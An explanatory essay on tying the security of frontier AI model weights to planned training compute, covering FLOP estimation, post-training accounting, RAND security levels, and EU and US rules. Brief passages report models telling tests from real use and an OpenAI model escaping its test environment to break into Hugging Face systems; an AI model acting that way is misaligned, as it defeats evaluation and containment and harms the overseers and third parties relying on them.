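# Matching the security of an AI training run to its size

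## Why tie security to the size of a training run

Compute-indexed security means deciding how strongly to protect an AI model from theft based on how much computation its developer plans to use to train it. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, suggested it in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper mostly about regulation. It applies to the largest general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents. It addresses the problem that a developer has to set up its defences before anyone knows what the model will be able to do.

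### Weights, training runs and compute

A modern AI model is a neural network made of layers of simple, connected processing units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the model's mistakes. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two phases of training. In pre-training, the model processes a huge amount of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems.

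A training run is the continuous computation that produces the weights. The developer periodically saves a copy of the current weights, called a checkpoint, so that a hardware failure does not wipe out weeks of work.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It differs from a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it completes 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

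Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 2 trillion weights, of which 400 billion are active at any one time, on 40 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). If post-training adds 30% to the compute, the model requires about 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP in total, or some 660,000 weeks of work for a single A100 at full speed.

### Why nobody can recall a stolen copy

At two bytes per weight, the invented model would take up about 4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, studied the theft of such files, drawing on interviews with about thirty experts. It explains that the weights are the product of all the data, algorithms and compute used in training. The compute reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the model, someone who copies the weights also needs only computing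 power and the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of its layers and connections. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens of generated text, and a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

A developer that offers a model over the internet can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests, close an account or withdraw the model. None of these measures affects a copy on someone else's computers, and whoever holds that copy can make more. RAND knew of one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had leaked and was permanently out of its developer's control. It cited press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

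Weights are easier to guard than some other secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with research know-how, which sits in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A developer can keep the weights on a few secured servers. This makes sense only if the developer means to keep them private, because there is no point in protecting particular copies of a model that anyone can download.

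### The argument from timing

Heim and Koessler note that before a training run begins, a developer knows fairly well how much compute the run will use, but not what the finished model will be able to do. The amount of compute follows from the model's design and the amount of data, and developers calculate it before committing tens of thousands of chips and millions of dollars. Capabilities cannot be tested until training is under way. Developers could in principle rely on forecasts before then, but Heim and Koessler judged these highly unreliable because forecasters disagreed so much with one another.

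A model's weights are on the developer's servers throughout training, before the test results are in. RAND lists training as one of five environments in which a model needs protection, and a checkpoint from the last days of pre-training will be nearly as good as the final pre-trained model. A developer that waits for test results before choosing its defences therefore trains the model with whatever defences it already has, and it can't undo a theft that happens during that time.

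So the choice has to rest on something the developer knows early, and Heim and Koessler propose compute. They call the resulting measures "compute-indexed precautions". Their example is strong cybersecurity for compute-intensive runs, to reduce the risk of theft or unauthorised access. The passage is only a few sentences long and gives no figures for how much security a given amount of compute should require.

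A developer knows the number of weights in advance as well as the compute, but Heim and Koessler point out that some designs greatly increase the number of weights without necessarily making the model more capable. The invented model has such a design, since it uses only a fifth of its weights at a time. Compute reflects both the active weights and the amount of data. A measure called effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms, might track capability more closely, but a developer can calculate it only after measuring how well the trained model performs.

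Compute is a reasonable basis for setting security if it indicates danger better than anything else the developer could go by on the day before the run, even if it is not a good measure. If the developer instead protected every run equally, it would either leave its largest models exposed or burden small experiments with restrictions they don't need. Underprotecting a dangerous model can also lead to a loss that nobody can reverse, while overprotecting a harmless one wastes money and slows people down only until the developer notices and stops. That difference is a reason to err toward stronger security, but if compute had nothing to do with danger, there would be no basis for spending more to protect large runs.

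### From compute to loss, capability and risk

Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They reason that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk.

Loss is the amount of error in a model's predictions, for instance when it guesses the next word of a text. Researchers have found that loss falls smoothly as compute grows, following regular relationships known as scaling laws. This is the best-supported step in the argument, but it holds for a given design and training method, and methods improve. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the compute that language models needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a developer two years from now could match the performance of today's run with an eighth of the compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends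 in AI, calls this a gain in software efficiency.

Lower loss usually goes with greater capability, though the gains can come in jumps. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes how early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until scores rose abruptly at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to tests that count only exact answers and so hide steady progress towards them. They may be right, but this helps a developer planning its security only a little, because many tasks require exact answers and it is hard to choose a smoother measure that would have predicted the jump.

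Post-training weakens this link further. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pre-training loss can help to forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but does not depend on the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that follows. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives some of his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal index of capability and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149.

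In 2024 Heim and Koessler expected post-training to improve models without letting them catch up with models that had orders of magnitude more pre-training compute. The comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 does not refute this, because it does not include how much compute each model took. But Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, which makes pre-training compute a less complete guide to capability. And according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), most of the Claude models that the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The invented run would use more compute than any of those.

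Whether a capable model is dangerous depends on the world around it. Heim and Koessler mention the number of people willing and able to misuse it, how well society copes with attacks and failures, and whether the technology helps defenders more than attackers. For example, a model that finds flaws in software is a bigger threat if the flaws take a year to fix than if they take a day.

Each imperfect link weakens the overall relationship between compute and risk. If each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure) and the errors were independent, compute and risk would have a correlation of only about 0.5. That would be enough to sort runs roughly into those that need attention and those that probably don't, but it would be a poor basis for a final verdict on any one model.

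### A first filter, and what comes after it

Heim and Koessler similarly conclude that a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which extra duties or precautions apply, should serve as an initial filter to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look. In their view, crossing the threshold can justify notifying a regulator, testing the model and taking a few key precautions, but it should not ultimately determine which protective measures the model needs.

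Heim and Koessler add that the cruder the measure, the less costly and less definitive the requirements that depend on it should be. Strong security can be very costly, which fits this rule poorly, but it can also be temporary. They write that companies should have the option to relax their security again if they establish that a model stays below a specific level of capability or is otherwise safe enough. They also hold that stricter requirements should come with higher thresholds, other things being equal, which favours keeping the heaviest protection for the largest runs. RAND similarly suggests that developers might apply security measures by default to potentially risky models that nobody has yet assessed.

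A developer may find it hard to justify relaxing any security measures. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that a model lacks a capability. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss dangerous abilities. And a thief could train stolen weights further, so the tests would also have to cover what the model might do after more post-training.

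Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, assign different roles to three kinds of threshold. They see compute thresholds as an initial filter for scrutiny, oversight and precautionary measures, and give security as an example of such a measure.

A capability threshold is an AI ability, such as giving instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, that makes extra safety measures necessary. Koessler and colleagues want these thresholds to be the main trigger for further measures, up to pausing the work.

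A risk threshold is a direct limit on the probability of a given level of harm. Other industries have long used them. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Risk thresholds would be the ideal basis for decisions about AI too, but nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

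For the invented run, the developer would use the planned compute of 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP to choose how to guard the servers on the first day. It would use tests during and after training to decide whether to strengthen or relax that protection, and whether to release the model. Before any of this, it would have used risk estimates to decide which test results should cause alarm. Falling below the compute threshold does not show that a run is safe. Koessler and colleagues say that compute should not determine when a risky activity may go ahead.

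### Levels of protection, and rules that tighten

A developer that wants to match security to compute needs a scale for measuring security. RAND's scale has five security levels, each matched to a grade of attacker that RAND calls an operational capacity (OC1 to OC5).

- SL1 can probably stop amateurs, including more experienced hackers who attack at random.
- SL2 can probably stop most professional attackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target.
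- SL3 can probably stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees.
- SL4 can probably stop most standard operations by the leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states, which RAND considered impossible to achieve in 2024.

RAND did not specify which models need which security level. Under Heim and Koessler's precautions, the developer would choose, at least where the law doesn't set a level. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wants governments to have a growing role in that choice.

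Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, points to the same timing problem. Regulating specific capabilities would be more direct, but people often learn of these only after training or even after release, and by then someone may have stolen the model. Governments therefore use compute as a stand-in for capabilities. When Belfield wrote, 10^26 FLOP had emerged as a common threshold for additional scrutiny.

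Under Belfield's proposal, companies would first have to tell the government how they protect their training process and weights. The security rules would become stricter and more detailed as models become more capable, and could be expressed in terms such as RAND's security levels. According to Belfield, no company met SL3 in 2024, and companies aiming for SL4 or SL5 might need help from their country's intelligence and security agencies. Companies would also have to announce large training runs, and governments could later require a risk assessment before each run and, eventually, official approval. To enforce the rules, governments could allow only companies that accept oversight to access advanced chips.

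The compute threshold would rise over time so that the rules continued to cover only a small number of frontier systems. Those systems would face heavier demands, while older and smaller kinds of run would no longer be covered. Heim and Koessler put more emphasis on letting a developer remove precautions that prove unnecessary. The two proposals are compatible only if the stricter rules keep some procedure for exempting a large model that turns out to be harmless.

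Belfield's plan also started from American reporting rules in an executive order that President Trump has since revoked. More fundamentally, it depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous, expensive and visible concentrations of chips. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or if developers got better at spreading a run across many sites.

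## Estimating a run's compute before it starts

A developer can estimate training compute by counting the arithmetic operations that the model's design and data require, or by multiplying the speed of its chips by the time they will run. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, recommends that regulators ask for both figures. A large gap between them suggests a mistake or a false report.

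### Counting the model's arithmetic

For most language models, a short formula is enough:

training compute ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

The 6 comes from the two passes that training makes over each token. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token, and each active weight takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the training algorithm works out how to change the weights to reduce the error. This takes about four operations per weight: two to trace the error back through the layers and two to calculate the change to the weight.

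Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns that some measuring software counts a multiplication and the addition that follows as one operation. Chip makers usually count them as two when they state a chip's speed. A developer that mixed up the two conventions would get an estimate of the run's compute that was off by a factor of two.

The formula counts only active weights because many large models use only some of their weights to process each token. These models, called mixtures of experts, contain many sub-networks, or experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The weights in the other experts add no compute for that token. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, has 1.04 trillion weights but uses only 32 billion for each token.

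The invented model has 400 billion active weights and trains on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

If the developer mistakenly used all 2 trillion weights, its estimate would be 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the correct figure. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI models use the total number of weights in the formula, but only for dense models, in which every weight is always active.

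The formula leaves out some of the computation that relates each token to the others in the same text. This computation grows with the length of the text, but omitting it usually has little effect on the estimate. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. Only about 5% of that model's training used very long texts. A developer that trained mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens would need the detailed count.

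### Counting the chips

The second method needs four numbers:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the number of operations per second a chip could theoretically perform, and utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves in practice. Chips lose time moving data through memory and waiting for earlier steps to finish. According to Erben and colleagues, language-model training typically achieves 20% to 60% of peak speed.

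Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s in a common 16-bit number format. Suppose the invented run uses 28,000 of these chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% utilisation:

28,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 9.57 × 10^25 FLOP

The two results match so closely only because the example's numbers were chosen to agree. Erben and colleagues report a comparison of 23 real models in which the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4. The gap can reach a factor of two when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs.

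Utilisation is the hardest of the four numbers to know in advance. The same chips would perform 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilisation and 1.2 × 10^26 at 50%. Epoch AI assumes only 15% to 35% for pre-training when it estimates what models cost. A developer can estimate utilisation more accurately than these general ranges allow by measuring it in the small trial runs that usually come before a large one.

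Peak speed also depends on the number format. Chips typically work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so the developer has to use the peak speed for the format it will train in. Each operation still counts as one, whatever its precision, according to both the European Commission and the *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers.

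Before a run, the first formula is usually the better guide because it depends on choices the developer has already made. The chip count becomes more useful once training is under way because it covers all the computation the chips do, including any from unusual training methods that the formula doesn't fit.

### Adding post-training

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training software scores each attempt and uses the scores to adjust the weights. This takes more arithmetic per token than pre-training because the model has to generate the text it learns from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts two operations per active weight to generate a token, which takes one forward pass, and the usual six to train on it. Some methods also run the token through a reference copy of the model, which adds two more. The total is 8 or 10 operations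 per active weight for each token, so a developer that used 6 would underestimate this phase's compute by 25% or 40%.

In the invented run, post-training adds 30%, or about 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP. If all of it went into reinforcement learning, it would cover between 7 and 9 trillion tokens of the model's own attempts. Post-training brings the total to about 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP, past the 10^26 threshold that some laws use.

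Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently, because generating text makes poorer use of a chip than training does. Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 5% to 20%. At 10%, the invented run's 28,000 chips would need about 120 days for post-training, longer than for pre-training, even though post-training involves less than a third as much arithmetic. A developer that estimates compute from its chips therefore has to calculate each phase separately. If it assumed 40% utilisation throughout, it would overestimate the compute used for reinforcement learning by a factor of four. In this example, the developer would also have to guard the weights for more than twice as long as pre-training alone takes.

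### Which computation counts

The hypothetical run exceeds 10^26 FLOP only if post-training counts, and experts have disagreed about whether it should. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training. They noted that scaling laws describe the effect of pre-training compute, so researchers had no similar evidence for a combined total. Fine-tuning (further training on selected data) usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, often after it has passed to another company, so someone would have to measure the combined total again each time.

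The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines training compute more broadly. Recital 111, an explanatory passage in its preamble, includes all the computation meant to make a model more capable before its release, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training data produced by a model).

Heim and Koessler's point about size no longer holds for many models. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 reasoning model on post-training, according to Erben and colleagues. The coding-tool company Cursor wrote in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that post-training that model took more compute than pre-training its base model. For its successor, Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor's own training made up 85% of the total compute, according to the newsletter *Model Drop* (2026).

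Cursor may not be typical, because it makes specialised coding models and built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, which another company had pre-trained. But OpenAI seems to have relied heavily on post-training too. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that the gains over 18 months came from post-training and more reinforcement learning. It gives no percentages for this claim. The known shares for post-training range from about a fifth to more than four-fifths, so a developer can't borrow a standard figure. If post-training made up 85% of the invented run's compute, the total would be 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 1.25 × 10^26.

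Heim, a co-author of the 2025 study, has since recommended a broader count that covers all computation that directly updates the released model's weights, including post-training. Erben and colleagues say their advice would probably have been different a year earlier, before reasoning models such as R1.

Adding post-training compute to the total still doesn't capture the full effect of post-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training improvements can be equivalent to multiplying training compute by 5 to 20.

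### The European Commission's rules

The European Commission tells developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 such samples and trains on only the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

Generating synthetic training data can add noticeably to a run's compute. Suppose that 4 trillion of the invented run's tokens came from an older model with 100 billion active weights, and that the developer kept one sample in ten. The older model would have generated 40 trillion tokens. At two operations per active weight for each token, that takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which adds about 6% to the total.

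The Commission lets developers leave out:

- tests of the finished model, including attempts to make it misbehave
- exploratory research and failed experiments, where only the researchers' lessons carry over
- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- the training of separate models that score the main model's answers
- the training of a parent model used for distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs
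- calculations that the chips repeat only to save memory

The Frontier Model Forum likewise leaves out repeated calculations and discarded versions of a model. It accepts simplifications that together change the total by less than 5%. If a developer makes several variants of one base model that each exceed a threshold, the Forum wants it to report only the best one in a fixed period, such as six months.

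Unlike the Commission, Erben and colleagues would leave the compute used to generate synthetic data out of the total altogether. A developer can reuse such data for other models or buy it from someone else, and it would be odd for the total to depend on who generated it. They acknowledge that this is in tension with recital 111, which names synthetic data.

These exclusions make the count practical, but they also let a developer leave out a lot of work, for example by describing a compute-heavy branch of a project as an experiment. Distillation is the most important gap for security, because a small model that has learned from a company's best model can have abilities that its own training compute doesn't reflect. Anyone who stole its weights would get those abilities.

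A developer therefore needs an itemised record of compute rather than a single figure. The developer can use this record to calculate one total under the legal definition and another for its own security decisions. The second total includes the compute used to train parent models and anything else that made the weights more capable. If the legal definition changes, the developer can recalculate the legal total without reconstructing the run's history.

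### How the estimate changes as the plan develops

Erben and colleagues set out what developers typically know at each stage before pre-training. The last column shows what a developer can do with that knowledge.

| Time before pre-training | What the developer knows | What it can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 12 months | Rough number of weights, most compute available | An upper limit, from the chips |
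| 1 to 3 months | Design, rough size, amount of data | A first figure, from the formula |
| 2 to 6 weeks | Results of small trial runs | A better figure, with measured utilisation |
| Days to 2 weeks | Final design, chips committed | A final forecast by both methods |

Even the earliest estimate is useful. A developer that has 28,000 H100s for 100 days can work out that pre-training is unlikely to exceed 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, because utilisation rarely rises above 60%.

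The plan can change after training begins. A developer pleased with a model's progress may train it on more data, which raises compute in proportion. With 50 trillion tokens instead of 40 trillion, the invented run's pre-training alone would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Some companies may also move towards updating a model continuously, so that compute builds up without a clear end. They would have to keep a running total and project it forward.

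Restarts have less effect. When hardware fails, the developer repeats the work done since the last checkpoint. A formula based on the planned tokens omits this repeated work, which the chip count includes. A chip failed about every three hours while Meta was training Llama 3, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this reduced utilisation by only about 1%. A restart matters more if the developer goes back to a much earlier checkpoint and abandons weeks of training. The abandoned branch doesn't count towards the final model's compute, but its checkpoints still need protection until the developer deletes them.

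A developer makes a larger error if it starts from an existing model and counts only its own compute. The Commission requires it to add the compute used to train any weights it reuses. It's less clear how to count compute when a developer combines several models. Erben and colleagues discuss ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, that a developer combines into one mixture of experts. They suggest counting only the largest, which gives 10^25 FLOP, because combining models may add little new ability. Under the Commission's rule, the total would be 10^26 FLOP. For security, the higher figure is the safer starting point.

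The European Commission is more lenient with companies that modify someone else's model. According to its *General FAQ*, such a company takes on a provider's legal duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, or about 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP for the invented model. A company could stay just below this threshold and still make the model much more capable, so the threshold is a poor guide to how well the company should guard the modified copy.

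A simpler mistake, when a run is split across several sites, is to count only one of them. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* names Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 as models trained across multiple chip clusters. The developer has to add up the compute from all the sites, using a separate utilisation figure for each if utilisation differs. The formula based on weights and tokens needs no such adjustment, so it is a good check on the total.

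### What margin to leave

The European Commission accepts any estimation method if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%, and it expects the developer to record its assumptions and uncertainties. For the invented run, this margin gives a range of 8.7 × 10^25 to 1.62 × 10^26 FLOP, which includes 10^26.

To be cautious, a developer choosing its security should use the top of the range. A run estimated at 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP or more could actually use more than 10^26. Under this rule, pre-training alone puts the hypothetical run above the 10^26 threshold, so the dispute over post-training doesn't affect its classification.

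A 30% error is small compared with the growth in training compute. Heim and Koessler put that growth at about fourfold a year and concluded that the exact method of measurement was not critical. At that pace, the compute used in the largest runs grows by 30% in a little over two months. A 30% error therefore matters mostly for runs close to a threshold, but leaving out a base model or a long phase of reinforcement learning can make the estimate several times too low.

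The developer should recalculate its estimate at each stage in the table and whenever it adds data, changes the model's size, adopts other weights or extends reinforcement learning. The end of pre-training is an especially good time to recalculate, because the developer can then replace its forecast for that phase with a measurement, and the main remaining uncertainty is the plan for post-training.

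### Loopholes and split runs

Some errors are deliberate. A company may want to stay below a legal threshold, and a team within a company may want to avoid the cost and delay of strict security.

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine the thresholds in the AI Act and the since-revoked American executive order, and discuss techniques that can raise a model's abilities with little or no increase in the compute that counts toward them. One technique is extensive fine-tuning. They would count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because it measurably improves general performance at about that point. Another is to reuse an existing model, for example through distillation, which they estimate can save up to 90% of the compute. A developer can also enlarge a trained model instead of starting again, saving 20% to 76%.

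The Commission's guidelines have since closed part of this gap by counting fine-tuning and the compute used to produce weights that a developer takes over. They still largely exclude distillation from a parent model and extra computation when people use the model. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute than the most efficient amount during use can usually make up for about 100 times less training compute.

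A regulator can check a reported figure by comparing the two methods' estimates with each other and with the energy the run consumed. This finds only gross errors, because the two estimates can differ by a factor of two for innocent reasons. Erben and colleagues treat a gap as implausible only when it exceeds a factor of ten. A regulator could also investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, though a better training method would produce the same pattern.

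Companies that rent out chips have more direct evidence, since they have records of how many chips a customer used and for how long. But these records give only an upper limit on the size of a training run, and they are less independent when the developer owns the chips. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments to obtain many of the records.

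A developer could try to defeat such checks by dividing a run among several accounts or providers, or by disguising it as other work. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that providers could detect this if they identified their customers, kept records of large jobs and shared key information with one another or with a regulator. Their argument depends on fewer than ten providers being able to host frontier training. They don't expect to catch every case, and would consider detection successful if it forced an evader to take three years or more, by which time the frontier would have moved on. They base their conclusions on an analysis of possible scenarios, and providers have only partly adopted the information-sharing that detection would require.

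Training spread over many small, privately owned sites would avoid the large cloud providers. Rahman (*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, 2026) simulated such runs on ordinary internet connections and found that they become much less efficient as they grow. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need billions of dollars of hardware and produce a model about as good as one from a well-planned central run a fifth of the size. Runs nearer 10^25 FLOP would be far cheaper, so lower legal thresholds are easier to evade this way. Rahman recommends protecting whistleblowers, tracking chips, examining companies' accounts and requiring owners to register clusters above a certain speed or memory size.

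Spreading a run across several sites also makes the weights harder to protect. In the simplest form of multi-site training, every site holds a full copy of the model, so a developer with a hundred sites has to secure all of them.

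## What the law requires above a compute threshold

As of December 2026, the European Union requires developers to protect the weights of models above a compute threshold. California requires the largest developers to publish their plans for protecting weights and to follow them, and New York will have similar requirements from January 2027. None of these laws sets a level of security for a given amount of compute, so developers still make much of that choice themselves.

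### American rules that lapsed or failed

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Companies developing or planning to develop models above these thresholds had to tell the government who held the weights, what physical and cyber security protected the weights, and how the companies protected the training process against sophisticated threats.

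The reporting duty covered planned runs, so the government could learn about a run's security before it started. But the order required only a report, so a company with weak defences could have complied by describing them truthfully. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting these reports every quarter from companies that expected to start a covered run within six months. It never completed the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

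California's SB 1047 came much closer to tying precautions to compute. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer would have had to set up reasonable administrative, technical and physical protections against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification. These would have had to suit the model's risks, including the risk from "advanced persistent threats" (skilled, patient attackers who often work for states). The developer would also have needed a way to shut the model down completely.

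Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he criticised its focus on the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous and the focus could give the public a false sense of security. This is a good reason not to treat small runs as safe, but a weaker reason not to guard large runs before anyone can test the resulting models.

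In January 2025, shortly before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued an export rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It required a licence to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with an exception for many transfers to companies based in the United States and close allies. The rule governed deliberate transfers, such as sending weights to a foreign data centre, and did little about theft from a server in the United States. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

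### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has two compute thresholds for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers have to document these models, but crossing this lower threshold does not oblige them to protect the weights.

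The security duty applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk specific to the most advanced models that could seriously affect public health, safety or society as a whole. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the Act's text as of 27 July 2026, the law presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. That is a tenth of the usual American figure. The Commission can also designate a smaller model. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package meant to simplify the rules, amended the Act in July 2026 but kept the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

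The Act calls the responsible company the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that the model will pass it. The Commission's 2025 guidelines add that providers should estimate their compute before the main pre-training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider reports it to two significant figures and explains how it was calculated. Otherwise, the provider should keep monitoring its compute in case the plan changes.

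*Article 55*, from the online copy of the law hosted by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, lists four duties for providers of these models. They must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Unlike Biden's order, the Act requires actual protection, though it doesn't define "adequate".

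The Act's preamble extends the security duty, where appropriate, to the model's entire life. The Commission considers that life to begin at the start of the main pre-training run and to include all the developer's later work on the model. So the duty covers unfinished weights as well as the released model. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, also treats the exfiltration of weights as a serious incident that the provider must report.

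These requirements may not apply to a model that its developer never intends to release. 虎嗅网's *当"未发布AI模型"进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Its example is an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing the model internally and had no plans to release it.

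In its guidelines, the Commission narrows this gap by expecting companies to notify it when they train a model "with a view to" placing it on the market. The guidelines don't clearly cover a model that a company trains for its own use, which a thief may want just as much. They also aren't binding. They set out how the Commission will enforce the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively.

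### What the EU's Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice spells out what "adequate" means in a list of measures. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting, and the Commission published the final version in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that applies to models with systemic risk.

Companies can choose whether to sign the Code. A signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, and the Commission then focuses on checking that it does. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information.

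Each signatory must set a "Security Goal" that lists the attackers its defences are meant to stop. The list must include outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders, and any others the signatory expects. The signatory must consider the current and expected capabilities of its models when drawing up the list.

The Code doesn't name states as potential attackers. A company that expects foreign intelligence agencies to try to steal its weights would have to include them, but it makes that judgement itself. The two groups the Code does name resemble the crime syndicates and insiders that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop. But the Code doesn't specify how skilled or well funded these attackers might be, so two companies could name the same groups and build very different defences.

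The Code mentions RAND's report only as an example of guidance. Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a report that explains, among other things, how its security measures meet its goal and how far they follow international standards or guidance such as RAND's. The final Code does not set SL3 as a minimum, but an earlier draft seems to have been stricter. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, wrote a template for companies' safety frameworks and notes that an older version of the template followed the Code's third draft. A document that appears to be that older version calls for security measures that meet at least SL3.

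For weights that a company hasn't released, the Code's measures include:

- keeping a secure register of every device and location that stores a copy
- controlling access to those devices, with an alert if someone copies weights to an unmanaged device
- encrypting stored and transported weights, and decrypting them only into temporary memory for legitimate use
- using hardware that protects the weights during computation, where appropriate
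- admitting only necessary staff to data centres, and inspecting the sites for unauthorised people and devices
- checking at least every six months which people and programs have access
- making it harder to extract weights through the software that uses them, for instance with an output-rate limit
- checking the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could gain access

Signatories also have to train staff to recognise insider threats, isolate models so they can't copy themselves to outside systems, and test their defences with simulated attacks. They need regular outside security reviews, as appropriate, if their own expertise is inadequate. A signatory can replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but has to justify the change in its report.

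The list is fairly specific about the kinds of protection required but vague about how strong they must be. For example, a company could set its output-rate limit so high that a thief could still copy a whole model in a day. Only the Security Goal, which the company writes itself, connects each measure to an attacker.

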